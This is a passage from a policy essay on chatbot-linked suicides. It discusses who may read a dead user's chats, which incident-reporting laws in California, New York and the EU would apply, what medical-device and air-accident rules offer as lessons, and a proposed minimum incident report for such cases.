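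Reiley answered in the same magazine on 9 October, calling the appeal to privacy "a little rich" from an industry that makes money from personal information. She also rejected the claim that experts don't know what to do, writing that researchers had been asking "loud and clear" for user data. TMZ's *Sam Altman Ripped By Suicide Victim's Mother* (2026) reports that she would gladly hand over Sophie's chats if they helped researchers learn what moves a person from vague suicidal thoughts to carrying out a plan.

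Altman and Reiley may both be right about the experts, who could be unsure what to do because they haven't seen the data. The disagreement over consent is harder. If only the user can give it, researchers can never see the conversations of someone who died without agreeing beforehand, and those conversations matter most to this research.

There are still good reasons to restrict access strictly. Sophie told ChatGPT things she hid from her parents and her therapist. Another user might confide abuse by a relative who later becomes their executor. Chats also contain the secrets of friends and partners who never agreed to share them. If people believed that strangers might read their messages after they died, some would stop writing honestly about suicide, and the chatbot would have fewer chances to direct them to help.

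However, OpenAI already lets some outsiders read chats. International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily* describes an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which found that OpenAI had hired hundreds of contractors to read excerpts of real conversations and rate possible replies from one to seven. The contractors also see a summary of the user's past interactions. A filter first removes names, addresses and other identifying details, but OpenAI acknowledged that the filter can miss unusual ones. The setting that allows this review is on by default for ordinary consumer accounts.

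Project Lily weakens the argument that nobody outside the company should ever read such conversations. It also shows why users might distrust a new arrangement. Two users have filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" review millions of chats without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. A study of a death would be more intrusive than most of this review, because researchers would need months of one person's messages in chronological order.

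Strict privacy rules can make an exception for research on deaths. US health privacy rules, for example, let a hospital give researchers a dead patient's records without the family's consent if the study concerns people who have died and needs those records. The rules don't require hospitals to share these records, and they generally don't apply to chatbot companies.

### Four options between refusal and release

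OpenAI could ask users in advance who may read their chats after they die, as health services ask people about organ donation. An account setting might let them choose researchers, a named relative or nobody. This comes closest to meeting Altman's condition. The company should ask at an ordinary moment, since a person in crisis isn't well placed to decide. It would also need a separate procedure for children. Most people might not answer, and a setting that allows access by default would be open to the same complaint as Project Lily.

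The estate could consent instead. Reiley doesn't need OpenAI's permission to share the copy she has, though she can't supply the deployment record. But answering her question about what moves a person from thoughts to a plan would take a case-control study rather than one conversation history, and families who volunteer for such a study are unlikely to be typical. Suppose 300 of 1,000 users who died had received a harmful reply. If 40% of their families donated the chats, compared with 10% of the other families, 120 of the 190 histories researchers received (63%) would contain a harmful reply, even though only 30% of the users who died had received one.

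A secure research room could reduce that bias by letting researchers study the chats of people whose families hadn't volunteered. Approved researchers would analyse the chats on controlled computers and take away only results that staff had checked for identifying details. Britain's Office for National Statistics runs such a service for sensitive government data. A trusted third party could match accounts with death registers, so that the researchers never saw names and the company never received the medical records. The researchers would still need a legal basis for using the chats without individual consent. It would be better if someone other than the chatbot company ran the room, because the company could withdraw access when the results were embarrassing.

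Vetted investigators would be better for examining a single death than a research room, which is designed to prevent individuals from being singled out. An investigator with a legal duty of confidentiality could read the full transcript, ask for the deployment record and publish only the parts needed to explain the findings. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets vetted researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines, but only to study broad risks. This access covers a chatbot only if the European Commission designates the service.

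Judge Stein gave the New York plaintiffs controlled access to users' chats. Lee reports that he distinguished the chats from secretly recorded phone calls because users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI. That reasoning supports controlled access in a lawsuit, but it doesn't show that a man who typed his worst thoughts into a chatbot expected researchers to read them.

### Which incidents the law makes companies report

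Access to records helps only if someone knows that an incident has occurred. Five sets of rules come closest to requiring a company to report a failure like the one in the composite case.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Contents | Would one suicide count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots, to the state Office of Suicide Prevention | A yearly deadline, starting on 1 July 2027 | Number of crisis referrals; procedures for handling suicidal thoughts | Not as an incident |
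| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest AI models, to the state Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident" | Date, reason it qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | Almost certainly not |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of the largest AI models, to a state office | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | Almost certainly not |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | A serious incident, including a death, with a known or suspected link to the system | Notice of the incident, followed by an investigation | Yes, but few general-purpose chatbots are high-risk |
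| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office | A serious incident, including a death, with a known or reasonably suspected link to the model | Chain of events, model, relevant inputs and outputs, failed safeguards, root cause | Yes, if the company suspects a link |

SB 243 has applied since January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. ChatGPT arguably fits, though OpenAI could dispute that. Operators must have and publish a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. People injured by a violation can sue.

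Its yearly report contains no personal information and gives only the total number of referrals. If one chatbot makes a referral in 90,000 of its 100,000 conversations with suicidal users, and another does so in 100,000 of 300,000, the second would report the higher number even though it made no referral in 200,000 conversations, compared with 10,000 for the first. The total is lower when a chatbot fails to recognise danger. The man in the composite case, for example, would not be counted, because the chatbot never gave him a crisis line.

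SB 53, also in force since January 2026, does require reports of individual incidents, normally within 15 days, but it was designed for disasters. One kind of critical safety incident is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Others include the theft of model weights and loss of control of a model, if either leads to death or injury. "Loss of control" would have to be stretched a long way to cover a chatbot that encourages suicide. The public will see only anonymous, combined information in the state's yearly summaries, the first due in 2027.

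The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York amended it to follow California's approach closely, except that developers have only 72 hours to report an incident. Faster reporting would be valuable after a cyberattack, but it makes no difference to a single suicide that falls outside the definition of a reportable incident.

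The EU AI Act has a much broader definition. A serious incident includes a malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one person's death. The provider must report a death within ten days of learning of it, then investigate. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. This requirement would help preserve the evidence for a replay test.

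However, Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and certain regulated products. A general-purpose chatbot doesn't become high-risk merely because people confide in it. The Act's logging rules also apply only to high-risk systems, which must record events automatically, and their providers must keep the logs for at least six months. Even if these rules had applied to the chatbot Bowen Wan used, the six months could have ended before her parents sued, which was more than eight months after she died.

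The EU has also postponed its duties for high-risk AI to December 2027 for most listed uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The delay covers the logging rules. The article on incident reporting is in a different chapter, but it has little to apply to until the high-risk categories take effect.

The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, comes much closer to letting someone investigate a case. It spells out a binding duty in the AI Act to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models, and the Commission has been able to enforce that duty since August 2026. After a death, the company must file a first report within ten days of learning that its model was involved, and further reports until the matter is resolved. Companies must describe the outputs that led to the incident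 and what contributed to those outputs, and keep the documents for at least five years.

Even so, a company has to report a death only if it believes or reasonably suspects that its model played a part. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death, and a company in that position might conclude that it has nothing to report. The rule makes the company judge what caused the injury, which is the harder of the two questions and the one where it has the most to lose. It is also unclear how far the duty extends to deaths outside Europe, such as Raine's in California or Mathias Habib's in Lebanon. The report goes to the AI Office in confidence, so a family might not learn that it exists.

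### Lessons from medical devices and air accidents

US medical-device rules set a lower threshold for reporting. A manufacturer normally has 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about information that reasonably suggests its device "may have caused or contributed to" a death or serious injury. Hospitals must report deaths too, so the regulator doesn't depend entirely on the manufacturer. Under the rules, a report is not an admission that the device was responsible. The FDA publishes many of these reports but warns that they don't prove cause and can't be used to calculate how often a device fails, because some incidents go unreported and not every account has been verified. A similar database for chatbots could alert investigators to a pattern across model versions, but it would not show whether any one reply contributed to a death. News coverage of a lawsuit could also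 suddenly increase reports without any change in the product.

Air-accident investigators examine individual cases in much more depth. Under international rules, they investigate only to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can obtain flight recorders and wreckage. It brings in technical staff from the airline and manufacturer but excludes people who represent claimants or insurers. Federal law bars its report from civil suits for damages, though its investigators' factual findings can be used. The NTSB may not publish cockpit voice recordings, but it can release the relevant parts of a transcript, which is a useful model for handling a dead person's chats. Unlike an airline after a crash, a chatbot company may never hear that a user has died, so investigators could miss cases.

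### A minimum incident report

A better rule would require the company to report a case when it learned, from a relative, coroner, lawyer, journalist or its own staff, that a user had died or been seriously injured, and found recent messages about self-harm, disordered eating or delusions in the account. The company would not have to decide what caused the death or injury. Many of these reports would concern deaths that the chatbot had nothing to do with, so nobody should treat the number of reports as the number of deaths chatbots caused.

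The report could be short:

- **Source:** who is reporting, how they learned of the incident, and when.
- **Injury:** its type and date, and whether an official record confirms it. The report should leave out the method.
- **Product:** the chatbot's name, its deployer and its vendor.
- **Deployment record:** a reference to the stored record for each reply in question, with any missing items listed.
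- **Conversation:** the dates of the first and last messages, the number of messages, and whether any are missing or deleted.
- **Warnings:** when classifiers flagged the user's messages or the chatbot's replies, what action followed, and whether a person reviewed them.
- **Replies of concern:** how many there were, who judged them and by what standard.
- **Failure cause:** each suspected cause, marked as confirmed, ruled out or untested, with the test used.
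- **Injury cause:** who is investigating it, if anyone. The company should not give its own verdict here.
- **Changes:** anything the company has altered since, and the date.
- **Preservation:** which records it has kept, until when, and how an authorised investigator can apply to see them.

The public version would name the product and give the general type of injury, the status of each suspected cause and the changes made. The regulator would hold the rest. In the composite case, the sister could learn from the report that the system had flagged her brother's message and done nothing, or that nobody had kept the classifier's results. An investigator could use either finding to decide where to look next.

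Companies would object to the cost. If a large vendor learned of 1,000 such cases a year and spent 40 hours on each, it would need about 22 full-time employees for the work. A company with hundreds of millions of users could manage that, but it would be a heavy burden for a charity like NEDA, so the vendor should have to complete the technical fields for its deployers. A company could also file the basic facts first and add test results later.

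Trade secrets are a fairer concern, because system prompts and thresholds can be commercially valuable. Publishing them could also help users get around safeguards. But the report only has to cite those records, and investigators could read the full text in confidence. A company would still reveal something by admitting, for example, that it had changed a threshold after a death, but the public interest in knowing that seems greater than the advantage to a competitor.

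The legal risk is the hardest problem to address. A company that expects plaintiffs to quote its report may investigate less, or let its lawyers direct the investigation so that the findings stay privileged. Legislators could copy parts of both older systems by providing that a report is not an admission and keeping its conclusions about cause out of civil trials. They should still let families obtain the underlying chats, logs and test results through discovery, since otherwise a company could protect damaging evidence by putting it in a report. Some legal risk would remain under this compromise, because families who read the public version would know what to ask for, and some would sue who otherwise wouldn't have.
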